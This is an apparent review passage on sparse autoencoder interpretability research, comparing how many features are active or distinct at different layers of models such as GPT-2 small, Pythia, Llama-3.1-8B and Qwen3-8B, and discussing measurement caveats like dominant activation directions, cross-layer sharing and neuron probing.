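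For any two layers from 0 to 9, the SAE for the later layer uses more latents and still has a larger error. Reducing its L0 to match the earlier layer's would increase its error further, and matching the earlier layer's error would take even more latents. The later layer therefore needs more active latents to reach the same error. The fixed penalty affects the size of the gap but can't explain its direction. Dead latents can't explain it either, because the early SAEs had fewer usable latents and still did better.

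The size of the gap is less certain. Between layers 4 and 9, the loss with reconstruction stays at 3.44 or 3.45 while L0 rises from 33 to 71. Layer 9 therefore has about twice as many active latents as layer 4 at nearly equal delta loss. The comparison is imperfect because errors at different depths affect the loss differently.

The same reasoning gives some support for the fall at the end. Layer 11 has a lower L0 and a higher variance explained than layer 9, so by this measure it is easier to describe, and is close to layer 7. The fixed penalty wouldn't produce this drop. The average strength of an active latent (Bloom's L1 divided by L0) is 2.8 at layer 9, 4.0 at layer 10 and 4.6 at layer 11, so the penalty was weaker relative to the latents in the last two layers, which would normally raise L0.

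Layer 10 is ambiguous because it has fewer active latents than layer 9 but also a larger error. The last two layers have the worst prediction losses in the table. In those layers, fewer latents may be enough to reproduce most of the variance but not everything that affects the prediction.

Variance explained is also hard to compare across depth, because the share of variance that lies along the single most variable direction differs widely between layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this share for Pythia-160M. It is 5% at the embedding, 59% at layer 2 and between 87% and 93% from layer 3 to layer 8. It then drops to 45% at layer 10, rises to 64% at layer 11 and falls to 6% after the model's final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model it stays at about 4% to 5% throughout, so the dominant direction is a product of training.

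An SAE could reproduce that direction with very few latents. At layer 4, this would explain 93% of the variance, and an SAE with an FVU of 5% could still miss about three quarters of the variance outside that direction. At the embedding, an SAE with the same FVU would miss only about 5% of the variance outside it. Comparing layers at the same FVU can therefore make the middle of a network look much easier to describe than it is.

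If GPT-2 small has a similar direction, the true rise between the embedding and the middle layers is steeper than in Bloom's figures. The fall between layers 9 and 11 is less certain, because the comparison would depend on how much of each layer's variance lies along that direction. Leaving out the few tokens with extremely large activations, as Gemma Scope did with special tokens, should reduce the problem.

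The absolute numbers are also less certain than the order of the layers. Bloom's highest value is just over a third of the L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test suggested for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B is a larger model, so its activations may contain more features. But if Bloom's L0 values are also too low, 71 is the number of feature mixtures active at layer 9, rather than the number of individual features.

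### Do larger models show the same pattern?

Researchers have since trained SAEs on every layer of much larger models, but most of these collections weren't designed to measure how L0 changes with depth. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues plotted sparsity-fidelity curves for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at roughly evenly spaced layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They say performance is consistent and varies smoothly through the models. This counts against a sudden jump in difficulty at some depth, but they don't report that difficulty peaks in the middle layers or falls at the end.

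The most commonly used Gemma Scope SAEs can't show how the number of active features changes with depth, because the "canonical" SAE for each layer is the one with an L0 close to 100. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used these SAEs, along with transcoders chosen by hand in the same way. (A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation.) The transcoders for the first 11 layers of Gemma 2 2B have L0 values between 70 and 115, but this variation reflects which versions were available near 100 rather than a property of the model.

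In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs across all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents. All were TopK SAEs with 50 active latents, so any difference between layers could only appear in reconstruction quality. Their discussion of the full set covers SAE type, width and site, but doesn't describe a trend with depth.

SAE type had a large effect. On the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23, ReLU SAEs had about 150 active latents per token, while TopK SAEs with 50 did at least as well on both explained variance and delta loss. That threefold difference within a single layer is larger than the difference between layers 4 and 9 of GPT-2 small. Layers with quite different numbers of active features could therefore both have an L0 of 60 if their SAEs come from different collections.

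The final layer of Llama also behaved differently when He et al. applied their SAEs to the version of the model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. They saw no significant rise in L0 or delta loss except at that layer. They didn't investigate why, but the result means that measurements of a base model's last layer may not carry over to the chat version.

Two results from 2026 don't fit a simple rise and fall. *Less is Enough* (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream at layers 8, 16 and 24 of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. With the same dictionary capacity, the error was highest at layer 8, and the paper concluded that early layers are less compressible. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the error kept rising until layer 10 of 12. With only three layers tested, we can't tell where Llama's error peaks, or whether its embedding and first few layers are easy to describe, as they are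 in GPT-2. A dominant direction like the one in Pythia could also have lowered the error at layers 16 and 24 if the researchers didn't exclude the tokens that produce it.

The other exception comes from *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. SAEs recovered most of the original model's performance in the first two layers, much less in layers 2 to 4, and gradually more from layer 5 to layer 27, so the hardest layers to reconstruct were very near the start. Bloom's table shows a smaller effect of the same kind. The loss with reconstruction rises from 3.37 at layer 2 to 3.48 at layer 3, then falls to 3.44 at layer 4.

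A likely explanation is that the model is more sensitive to errors in these layers, not that more features are active there. In GPT-2 small, variance explained doesn't dip at layer 3, where the loss jumps. In the 2026 collection, variance explained also stayed substantial throughout the network at every width and L0. An error in layer 3 affects nearly all of the model's later computation, so even a modest one could raise the loss a lot. This doesn't explain the Llama result, which is based directly on reconstruction error.

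### MLP outputs in the middle layers

Accumulation in the residual stream could by itself make the number of active features rise with depth. Measuring MLP outputs instead avoids the most direct form of this accumulation.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a cross-layer transcoder to reconstruct the MLP outputs of all 36 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each layer had 32,768 latents, and in one version exactly 10 of them were active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, around 25% in most of the last layers, and under 4% in the very last one.

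In a second version, the researchers fixed only the total, at 360 active latents per token, and the split between layers was learned during training. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 latents, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16. The number then declined towards the end of the model, reaching 0.90 in layer 36. Between layers 5 and 27, a layer's number of latents was closely correlated (r = 0.85) with its error in the first version. In a JumpReLU version, where the split was also free to vary, the number peaked in the same layer and varied much more, from 1.35 to 28.49.

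These numbers are hard to compare across layers because a latent in an early layer can also help reconstruct the outputs of later layers. With 10 active latents per layer, the reconstruction of layer 3's output can use 30 latents, while that of layer 17 can use 170. Layer 17 still has a much higher FVU, so the middle layers do seem harder to reconstruct. The last layer can use all 360 latents, which could explain much of its low error and why it needs so few latents of its own. Zhuo and colleagues give this as the reason that the last layers receive so few, even where their outputs aren't especially easy to reconstruct.

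The opposite happens at the start of the model. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents, almost as many as layer 16, although its own output was easy to reconstruct. A latent there is especially useful because it can contribute to 34 layers with little extra overhead. The allocation therefore shows where latents most helped reconstruct the whole model, not how many features each MLP writes.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also supports the idea that middle MLPs are harder to describe, and its latents don't write to several layers. A Jacobian SAE is a pair of SAEs, one on an MLP's input and one on its output, trained so that each output latent tends to depend on only a few input latents. In the Pythia models tested, performance was generally poorer in the intermediate layers than in the early and later ones. The sparse connection requirement could contribute to this, so performance isn't a pure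 measure of how many features are active.

Together, the Qwen and Pythia results suggest that accumulation in the residual stream only partly explains the rise. Middle layers also seem to add outputs that are more complicated to describe than those of the first layers.

### The residual stream compared with MLP and attention outputs

Whether the residual stream needs many more active latents than a single layer's output depends on how we measure reconstruction quality. In Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU at all three sites but a higher delta loss in the residual stream, and McDougall and colleagues report the same pattern in Gemma 3. The three sites therefore have roughly similar L0 values at equal FVU, but matching them on delta loss would require more active latents in the residual stream.

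Comparing delta loss is somewhat unfair to the residual stream. Replacing one MLP or attention output with its average raises the loss far less than doing the same to the whole stream, so even a poor reconstruction of one output can have a low delta loss.

He et al. found instead that residual-stream SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B generally did better than those at other sites on L0, explained variance and delta loss. They suggest that a model may build a single feature from the outputs of several layers. Each output would then contain only a small part of the feature, which an SAE could treat as noise, while the residual stream would contain all of it.

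The two projects also measured reconstruction error slightly differently. He and colleagues calculated explained variance by dividing the squared error by the squared length of the activation, whereas FVU divides it by the activation's squared distance from the average. A large constant offset in the residual stream would therefore raise the explained variance under their formula. For example, if the average activation accounts for half of the mean squared length, an SAE with an FVU of 20% would have an explained variance of 90% instead of 80%. The difference in formulas can't explain the disagreement about delta loss, however.

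The two collections also measure attention at different points. Gemma Scope used the combined outputs of the attention heads before the final linear step that writes them into the residual stream, while Llama Scope used the attention layer's output, after that step. Their L0s for attention therefore describe different vectors. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained on MLP outputs tended to preserve the model's performance better than those trained on attention outputs, but the effect of an error again depends on how much the model relies on each site.

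The effect of preceding text also differs between sites. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error for attention outputs rose for about 100 tokens and then stayed nearly flat. For MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. They speculate that attention benefits from more preceding text, while MLPs do a lot of work that needs little context, such as recognising short phrases.

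The number of active latents can grow with context length. After training, He and colleagues replaced the rule of exactly 50 latents with a fixed threshold that 50 latents pass on average, which lets L0, the number of active latents, vary. On documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the length used in training, L0 rose from 50 to 55. The reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. Some of these increases may come from using the SAEs on longer texts than they had seen, but the results also fit the idea that a token with more text before it has more active features.

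## How many distinct features does each layer hold?

A layer's total number of features is harder to measure than the number active on one token, because a feature that appears once in ten million tokens still counts towards the total. It is easiest to count how many of an SAE's latents ever activate, but this count can't exceed the dictionary width. Adding up these counts for a whole model can also count some features more than once, because the residual stream carries features forward and the SAEs for several layers may all include the same one.

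### Live latents

Bloom's GPT-2 small SAEs each have 24,576 latents. About 19,700 are alive at the embedding, 21,200 at layer 3, 24,000 at layer 4, and all of them from layer 6 onwards. Once every latent is alive, the count equals the dictionary width, so it can't show whether later layers hold more features. A layer with 30,000 features and one with 3 million would both give a count of 24,576.

The rise before layer 6 isn't reliable either. Bloom's fixed sparsity penalty was relatively weak in later layers, which lets more latents activate on each token, so fewer die. Dead latents also don't mean that an SAE has run out of things to represent. GPT-2 has a separate embedding for each of its 50,257 tokens, about twice the number of latents in Bloom's SAE, yet a fifth of the latents at the embedding were dead.

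Training methods can change the number of live latents far more than depth does, as Gao's countermeasures against dead latents showed. Zhengfu He and colleagues had few dead latents in Llama-3.1-8B even without a loss term to revive them. They began training with 4,096 active latents, one for each dimension of the residual stream, and lowered the number to 50 over the first tenth of training. They also took about 10% inactive latents as a sign that training had gone well, and used that figure as a guide for every layer. Similar numbers of live latents across Llama's layers would therefore partly reflect this shared guide.

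The number of latents counted as inactive also depends on how much text is checked. He et al. call a latent inactive if it doesn't activate in 100,000 tokens, while Gao et al. use 10 million tokens. A latent that activates on average once per million tokens has a 90% chance of being counted as inactive under the first test and almost no chance under the second.

### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that doesn't need a cut-off for dead latents. They add up each latent's activation over a large sample of text and divide it by the total for all latents, which gives the latent's share, pᵢ. They then calculate the entropy of the shares, which is higher when the total is more evenly divided, and take its exponential:

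H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

F = exp(H(p))

Bereska and colleagues measure superposition as ψ = F/N, where F is the number of effective features and N is the number of dimensions in the activation.

If four latents each have a quarter of the total activation, H is ln 4 (about 1.39) and F is 4. If their shares are instead 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is about 0.94 and F is about 2.6, even though all four latents are still live. In a two-dimensional activation, ψ would be 2 in the even case and about 1.3 in the uneven one.

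The live count and F are both Hill numbers, a family of measures that ecologists use to count species. The live count gives every latent the same weight, however small its share. F gives more weight to latents with larger shares, and another Hill number, 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), gives them even more. For the uneven example, it equals 1.9.

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the smallest number of neurons that could represent the features without interference. This description seems too literal for features that can be active together. If the four features in the uneven example can occur in any combination, keeping them at right angles takes four dimensions, not 2.6. It is safer to treat F as a measure of how widely activation is spread over the latents. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks, not as an absolute count.

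They tested the measure on 100 small networks, each representing 20 features with five neurons. F calculated from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with F calculated directly from the networks' weights. They also trained SAEs of different widths on networks with 64 neurons. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or 1, F levelled off as the SAEs got wider. With a penalty of 0.01, F was still growing at 16 latents per neuron, which they attribute to feature splitting.

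The measurements on a language model used SAEs that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained on Pythia-70M, with 32,768 latents at every site. F rises in the early layers, falls in the middle, rises again and then falls at the end. It is highest for MLP outputs, lower for the residual stream and lowest for attention outputs.

The paper gives two values for the peak number of effective features, at MLP layer 1. A figure caption gives 10,000, and the text gives 5,600 out of 21,000 active latents. Both describe the peak as 20 times the number of neurons. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions at this site, so 10,000 would be 19.5 per dimension and 5,600 would be 10.9. The ratio therefore supports the caption's figure but doesn't account for the 5,600.

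There are also reasons to be careful about the shape of the curve. Pythia-70M has only six layers, so each of the two rises and two falls covers just one or two layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) reports L0 values from 54 to 108 for the SAEs, so they weren't matched on sparsity. Bereska and colleagues also cut each text to 512 characters, or very roughly 130 tokens, so features that depend on a longer context had little chance to appear.

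### What the effective count leaves out

The residual stream after a layer includes the layer's MLP output, so it probably holds at least as many features as that output. But its F is lower, likely because F depends on how activation is distributed as well as on the number of features.

A single strong latent can greatly reduce F. If 5,000 latents have equal shares, F is 5,000. If one more latent appears and takes 10% of the total activation, F falls to about 2,950. If it takes half, F falls to 141. A direction like the one that dominates Pythia-160M's middle layers could therefore lower F there without any loss of features. Bereska and colleagues summed activations over all token positions, including the first, which has an unusually long vector and makes up a larger share of the data in short texts. It isn't clear whether a direction like this dominates in Pythia-70M, but it could produce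 a dip in F in the middle of the network.

F is also insensitive to rare features. If 100 common latents share 90% of the activation equally and 20,000 rare ones share the rest equally, F is about 235. Doubling the number of rare latents to 40,000, with the same combined share, raises F only to 252. If a layer's rare latents represent thousands of individual people and places, most of them will barely affect F. The live count includes them if the SAE is wide enough and the sample is large enough, but it gives a latent that activates once, perhaps by mistake, the same weight as one that the model uses in every sentence.

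F is the better measure of how much of a layer's capacity is in regular use, but it is a poor measure of the size of the whole set. The live count is at best a lower limit on the number of latents an SAE could use.

### Wider dictionaries for deeper layers

Some researchers give later layers more latents because they expect more features there. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small eight-layer language model on 37 novels, mostly from the nineteenth century. Their TopK SAEs, each with 50 active latents, have 2,688 latents in layers 1 and 2, 3,584 in layers 3 to 5 and 4,480 in layers 6 to 8. The researchers chose these widths based on their assumption, so the widths aren't evidence that later layers have more features.

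In later layers, Mahran and Simbeck found far more latents that responded selectively to prompts about 11 themes, such as marriage, class and duty. The number rose from 4 in layer 1 to 147 in layer 7, and was 142 in layer 8. They interpret this as a greater density of features. Layer 7's dictionary has only 1.7 times as many latents as layer 1's, so dictionary size can't explain much of the 37-fold rise.

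The threshold for selecting latents is a more serious problem. In every layer, a latent had to reach an activation above 5.0 and be active on between 5 and 150 of the 665 prompts. From layer 1 to layer 8, the SAEs' squared error rose 13-fold even though the cosine similarity between the reconstructions and the originals rose from 0.71 to 0.83, so the activation vectors must have become much longer. A latent that accounts for the same share of a longer vector has a higher value and passes a fixed threshold more easily. Later layers may well have more features for these themes, but a threshold that scaled with the length of each layer's activation vectors would be a fairer test.

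### How many features do neighbouring layers share?

Bloom's twelve SAEs have 294,912 latents in total. If each feature lasted for four layers and had a latent in each, those latents would represent only about 74,000 distinct features. To count the distinct features, researchers need to know how many latents in each layer correspond to a latent in the layer before.

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared latents in neighbouring layers, counting two as a match if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.95. A latent "appears" if it has no match in the previous layer and "disappears" if it has no match in the next. More than half of the latents appeared and disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. They suggest that early layers may build up features for later use, after which the model drops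 them from the residual stream.

If half of the latents were new at every layer, a latent would last for two layers on average, and twelve dictionaries of Bloom's size would contain about 160,000 distinct latents. If 80% were new, a latent would last for 1.25 layers on average, and the dictionaries would contain about 241,000. In both cases, repeated features would make up a smaller share of the total than in the four-layer example.

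But an unmatched latent isn't necessarily a new feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on the same layer with the same settings but different random starting values. Depending on the model and layer, the SAEs shared between about 6% and 71% of their features. Suppose two SAEs trained on a particular layer share 50%. If half of that layer's latents also match the next layer's, the model's features may not have changed at all, and the twelve dictionaries might all describe the same 24,576 features. The share of unmatched latents between layers therefore needs to be compared with the share between two SAEs trained on the same layer.

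A correlation of 0.95 is also a strict requirement. Suppose two rarely active latents each activate on 1,000 tokens, always with equal strength, and 900 of those tokens are the same. Their correlation is only about 0.90, so Balcells and colleagues would count one as disappearing and the other as appearing, though many people would call them the same feature.

However, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, cite earlier work by Balagansky's group which found that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged across layers under a more lenient comparison. Their method pairs each latent in one layer with one in another by comparing the SAEs' weights. This tests whether two latents have similar directions, not whether they activate on the same tokens.

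A latent can behave very differently across layers even when its direction stays the same. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applied an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small to other layers without changing it. Its FVU was 0.14 at layer 8, 0.30 at layer 7 and 0.25 at layer 9, so it still described the nearest layers moderately well. The FVU was 0.47 at layer 6 and 0.77 at layer 4. At layer 10 it was 1.38, worse than always predicting the average activation.

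One of the SAE's latents activated on 1% to 3% of tokens at layer 8 but on 84% to 99% at layer 10. Another was active 6% to 38% of the time at each of the first 40 token positions in a text at layer 8, and always active at those positions at layer 6. Changes this large may come from a shift in the average activation or its length, because the SAE's thresholds suit only layer 8. High FVU at a distant layer therefore doesn't show that all the features there are different.

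The change between the first two layers looks more complete. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the 50 main dimensions of SAE dictionaries from neighbouring layers, on a scale where 1 means they span the same space. Between layers 0 and 1, the score was 0.26 in GPT-2 small and 0.23 in Gemma. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would score about 0.22, so the main dimensions of its first two dictionaries overlap only slightly more than they would by chance.

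### One dictionary for several layers

Training one SAE on several layers avoids having to match latents between layers afterwards. Lawson's group trained "multi-layer SAEs" on residual stream activations from all layers at once, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. The main experiments used five Pythia models, with 64 latents per dimension and exactly 32 active on each token at each layer. If the residual stream preserves features, a latent should switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones.

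Most latents were active at several layers over 10 million tokens, but at only one layer on any given token. For example, a latent might activate only at layer 2 for one token and only at layer 4 for another.

Lawson and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity spreads across layers by treating its activations as a distribution over layer numbers and calculating the variance. A latent active at one layer has a variance of zero, and one equally active at four consecutive layers has a variance of 1.25. Over all tokens, the variance for individual latents was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together. On a single token, a latent's variance was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens.

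These percentages correspond to different numbers of layers in different models. If overall activity is spread evenly across layers, 1% to 10% would correspond to a latent staying active for one or two layers in the six-layer Pythia-70M, and roughly two to seven layers in a 24-layer model such as Pythia-410M. Most latents in the plots for a single prompt were active at only one layer, so a minority that last much longer may account for much of the average.

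A latent can also switch off while its feature is still in the stream. Only 32 latents can be active at each layer, so a feature that becomes weak compared with newer ones drops out of the reconstruction. The model might also shift a feature's direction slightly at each layer, so that several latents represent it in turn. To test for this drift, Lawson and colleagues used a tuned lens, a learned linear map, to convert each layer's activations to the last layer's format. Latents were then active at somewhat more layers on a single token, but at fewer layers over all tokens. Drift that a linear map can undo therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason latents switch off so quickly.

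Crosscoders handle drift more directly. Jack Lindsey, Adly Templeton and colleagues introduced them in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). As *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each layer. It combines the encoders' outputs into one set of latents, and each latent has its own direction in every layer:

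reconstruction at layer l = b_l + f₁d₁,l + f₂d₂,l + …

Here f₁ is the same at every layer, but the direction d₁,l can change, so a feature that changes direction between layers can still count once. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lindsey's team found that a feature usually peaks at one layer but spreads substantially to the layers around it.

Crosscoders could also count too few features. If an early feature always leads to a different later one, such as the word "Paris" leading to the idea of a capital city, a single latent could represent both, with one direction in the early layers and another in the later ones. A crosscoder's total is therefore closer to the number of groups of features that activate together across layers than to the sum of each layer's features.

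### How much sharing saves

Lawson and colleagues compared SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M except the last. One multi-layer SAE with 32,768 latents performed about as well as five single-layer SAEs of the same width, which have 163,840 latents in total. This suggests that many latents in the single-layer SAEs are redundant. However, the multi-layer SAE was trained on more activations. Widening an SAE also often reduces error only slowly, so even if the layers had nothing in common, giving each a fifth of the latents might not raise the error much.

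Ghilardi and colleagues ran a comparison that addresses the second problem. They grouped neighbouring layers whose activations pointed in similar directions and trained one SAE per group, with 128 active latents and 16 latents per dimension. They compared these with separate SAEs for every layer, made small enough that the total number of latents was the same. They excluded the last layer because it was too different from the rest. In the table, the loss increase is delta loss as a percentage of the model's normal loss.

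| Model | Layers covered | Shared SAEs | FVU, shared | FVU, small separate | Loss increase, shared | Loss increase, small separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 6 | 0.108 | 0.115 | 6.01% | 7.37% |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | 9 | 0.138 | 0.146 | 5.94% | 7.10% |
| Pythia-1B | 15 | 6 | 0.182 | 0.188 | 6.43% | 8.10% |

Sharing was better in every case, which is good evidence that neighbouring layers have features in common. Full-size separate SAEs were better still, with an FVU about 0.015 lower than the shared ones and a loss increase about 0.6 percentage points lower. In Pythia-410M, shrinking the separate SAEs raised FVU by about 0.023, and sharing avoided 0.008 of that. Sharing also avoided about 1.2 of the 1.8 percentage points that shrinking added to the loss increase. In the other two models, sharing likewise avoided about a third of the extra FVU and two thirds of the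 extra loss. The features that matter most for prediction may therefore be the ones that neighbouring layers are most likely to share.

The groups contained one to four layers. In Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, the only groups of four were near the middle, at layers 7–10 and 5–8 respectively (counting from 0). This could mean that features persist across more layers there than elsewhere. But Ghilardi and colleagues grouped layers by the angle between their raw activations, without subtracting the average, so a strong direction shared by all the middle layers would also group them together.

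Within a group of layers, latents were usually most active at one layer but also active at its neighbours, especially early in the model. Ghilardi and colleagues summed activity over a million tokens, so this doesn't contradict the finding that a latent tends to be active at only one layer on a given token. The reuse they measured could come from the model detecting the same thing at different depths in different sentences, as well as from features that the residual stream carries forward.

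### Separating old information from new

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tried to remove carried-forward information before training the SAE. They chose several layers of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, and for each pair of neighbouring choices fitted a linear map A and a constant c that predict the later activation from the earlier one. They then trained an SAE on what was left:

residual = later activation − (A × earlier activation + c)

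The maps explained much of the later layers' variance, though in Gemma they explained less when the layers were further apart. The Pythia layers were 0, 6, 12 and 18, so much of the activation was predictable even across six layers.

Each SAE had 65,536 latents. In Pythia, with 40 to 320 latents active, the residual SAEs explained 70% to 83% of the variance that remained after subtracting the predicted part. With that part added back, they explained 78% to 86% of the original variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. Their decoder directions were also less alike. With 80 active latents, the average similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour was 0.189, compared with 0.222 for ordinary SAEs. The reduction in redundancy was modest, because this was the largest difference at any sparsity and even a similarity of 0.222 is far too low to indicate near-duplicates.

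The advantage of residual SAEs was clearer when the researchers replaced several layers in the same run. In Gemma, this raised the prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with residual SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones. In Pythia, residual SAEs did better only with at least 160 active latents. Ordinary SAEs seem to use some of their capacity on information that earlier layers already contain. This is another sign that adding up their latents overstates the number of distinct features.

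Poduval and colleagues don't estimate what share of latents is new at each depth, and that share can't be inferred from how much variance the maps explain. If Pythia-1.4B has a dominant direction like Pythia-160M's, a map could explain most of the variance by predicting that direction while missing thousands of smaller features. A linear map can also predict a feature that is new in the later layer if that feature is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Attention can cause the opposite error by copying a feature from another token. The map uses only the current token's earlier activation, so the copied feature stays in the map's residual and looks new, even if the model had already represented it one word earlier.

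## What kinds of features do early, middle and late layers hold?

The features in a layer depend on what information has reached it. At the embedding, a position contains nothing about the surrounding text, which strictly limits the number of possible activations. Later layers have no such practical limit. They also seem to hold different kinds of information, which helps explain why L0 rises over the early layers and may fall at the end.

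### From one token to many combinations

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts texts of up to 1,024 tokens. It starts by adding two vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the text, so about 51 million activations are possible at the embedding. An SAE with 50,257 latents for tokens and 1,024 for positions could reproduce every one exactly with an L0 of 2. The Pythia models bring in position later, inside the attention calculation, so their embedding has only one possible value per token and an L0 of 1 would be enough.

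Bloom's SAE for the embedding of GPT-2 small has an L0 of 12 and too few latents to give every token its own, so it has to represent many tokens by properties they share. The vocabulary limits the number of different activations, but we can't infer from that limit whether describing them by individual token or by shared properties is closer to how the model uses them.

This limit no longer applies once a position also contains information about earlier tokens. There are 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, possible pairs of the current token and the one before it, and 127 trillion possible combinations of three tokens. Most of these never occur in real text. But if only one pair in 10,000 were common enough to be worth representing, that would still be about 250,000 pairs, about five times the size of the vocabulary.

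How much added context increases the number of features depends on how the model represents combinations of properties. Suppose a layer records the current token (one of 50,257), which of 10 languages the text is in, and which of 20 subjects it is about. There are about 10 million combinations. If each property has its own feature, the layer needs only 50,287 features, and three are active at a time. If each combination has its own feature, the layer needs about 10 million, and one is active at a time. Adding context as separate features therefore raises L0 and hardly changes the total, while adding it through combinations multiplies the total and leaves L0 unchanged. Language models appear to use both methods, at different depths.

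### Neurons for phrases and neurons for contexts

The best evidence for this comes from individual neurons, so it doesn't depend on an SAE's width or sparsity penalty. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) studied the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. A k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, one neuron is enough to detect the property. If accuracy keeps improving as k grows, the information is probably spread over many neurons.

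Choosing which k neurons to use is difficult. For small k, the researchers used an algorithm guaranteed to find the best set. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time, from 256 down to one. They tested more than 100 properties in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of people named in the text.

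One category was compound words such as "social security", which mean something different from their parts. For each of 21 compounds, the probe had to distinguish texts ending in the full compound from texts ending in a word pair that contained only one of its two words. Many single neurons in the early layers did this almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons were active for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in Pythia-70M responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". But when Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three such neurons, the total separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed, because few other phrases activate all three strongly.

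Phrase features are especially well suited to superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at any given position. Features for different two-word phrases are therefore never active together, so they can't cancel each other out as overlapping features can when both are active.

The neurons' weights also suggest that superposition is concentrated in the early layers. A neuron that detects many phrases should have strong input weights and a large negative bias, which keeps it off unless enough of a phrase is present. The researchers found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the MLP layers. This evidence is indirect, since the expected pattern comes from an idealised model of phrase detection.

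Pythia's first MLP can't detect phrases because it runs in parallel with the first attention layer, so it receives only the current token. The second MLP is the first that can respond to combinations of tokens. If Bereska and colleagues numbered the layers from 0, the second MLP is also where they found the peak in the number of effective features in Pythia-70M.

To study broader contexts, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over a whole passage and trained probes to predict the passage's language, its programming language or the collection it came from. They found single neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that were active almost only in one context. A neuron in layer 6 of Pythia-1B responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting one French neuron to zero in Pythia-70M raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and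 barely changed the loss on other text.

It is hard to show that a neuron responds to only one context, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected). But titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section headings accounted for the rest.

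Each context feature adds far more to L0, the number of features active on a token, than a phrase feature does, because it is active on far more tokens. If 100,000 phrase features are each active on one token in 100,000, together they add 1 to L0. Fifty context features that are each active on 2% of tokens add the same amount. An early layer could therefore have far more features than a middle layer and still have a lower L0. Contexts also overlap, since the same word can be in French, in a speech and inside a quotation. This fits the rise in L0 towards the middle of the network, although Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure how many context features were active at once.

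### What changed with model size

When Gurnee and colleagues write that larger models have sparser representations, they mean that it takes fewer neurons to detect a property. This can't be compared with L0, which counts the features active on each token.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons, but the trend varied by category. It was clear for programming languages and facts about people. The number of neurons needed for parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size, and for some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest.

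The researchers suggest that increasing model size has two opposing effects. Larger models learn rarer features and have more neurons to represent them, but they can also split a general feature into several specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in all capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting. A probe for all capitals then needs several neurons, even if each specific feature has its own neuron.

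A probe that needs several neurons isn't enough to show superposition, because a model could represent "living female footballer" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football, without any overlap. The compound-word result is stronger evidence of superposition because the researchers also showed that the neurons respond to unrelated phrases.

Single neurons also mattered less in larger models. Removing a French neuron from the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the loss on French by 0.2%, compared with 8% in the smallest model. A likely reason is that the larger model has 524,288 neurons instead of 12,288 and can detect French in several ways.

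### Latents for single words

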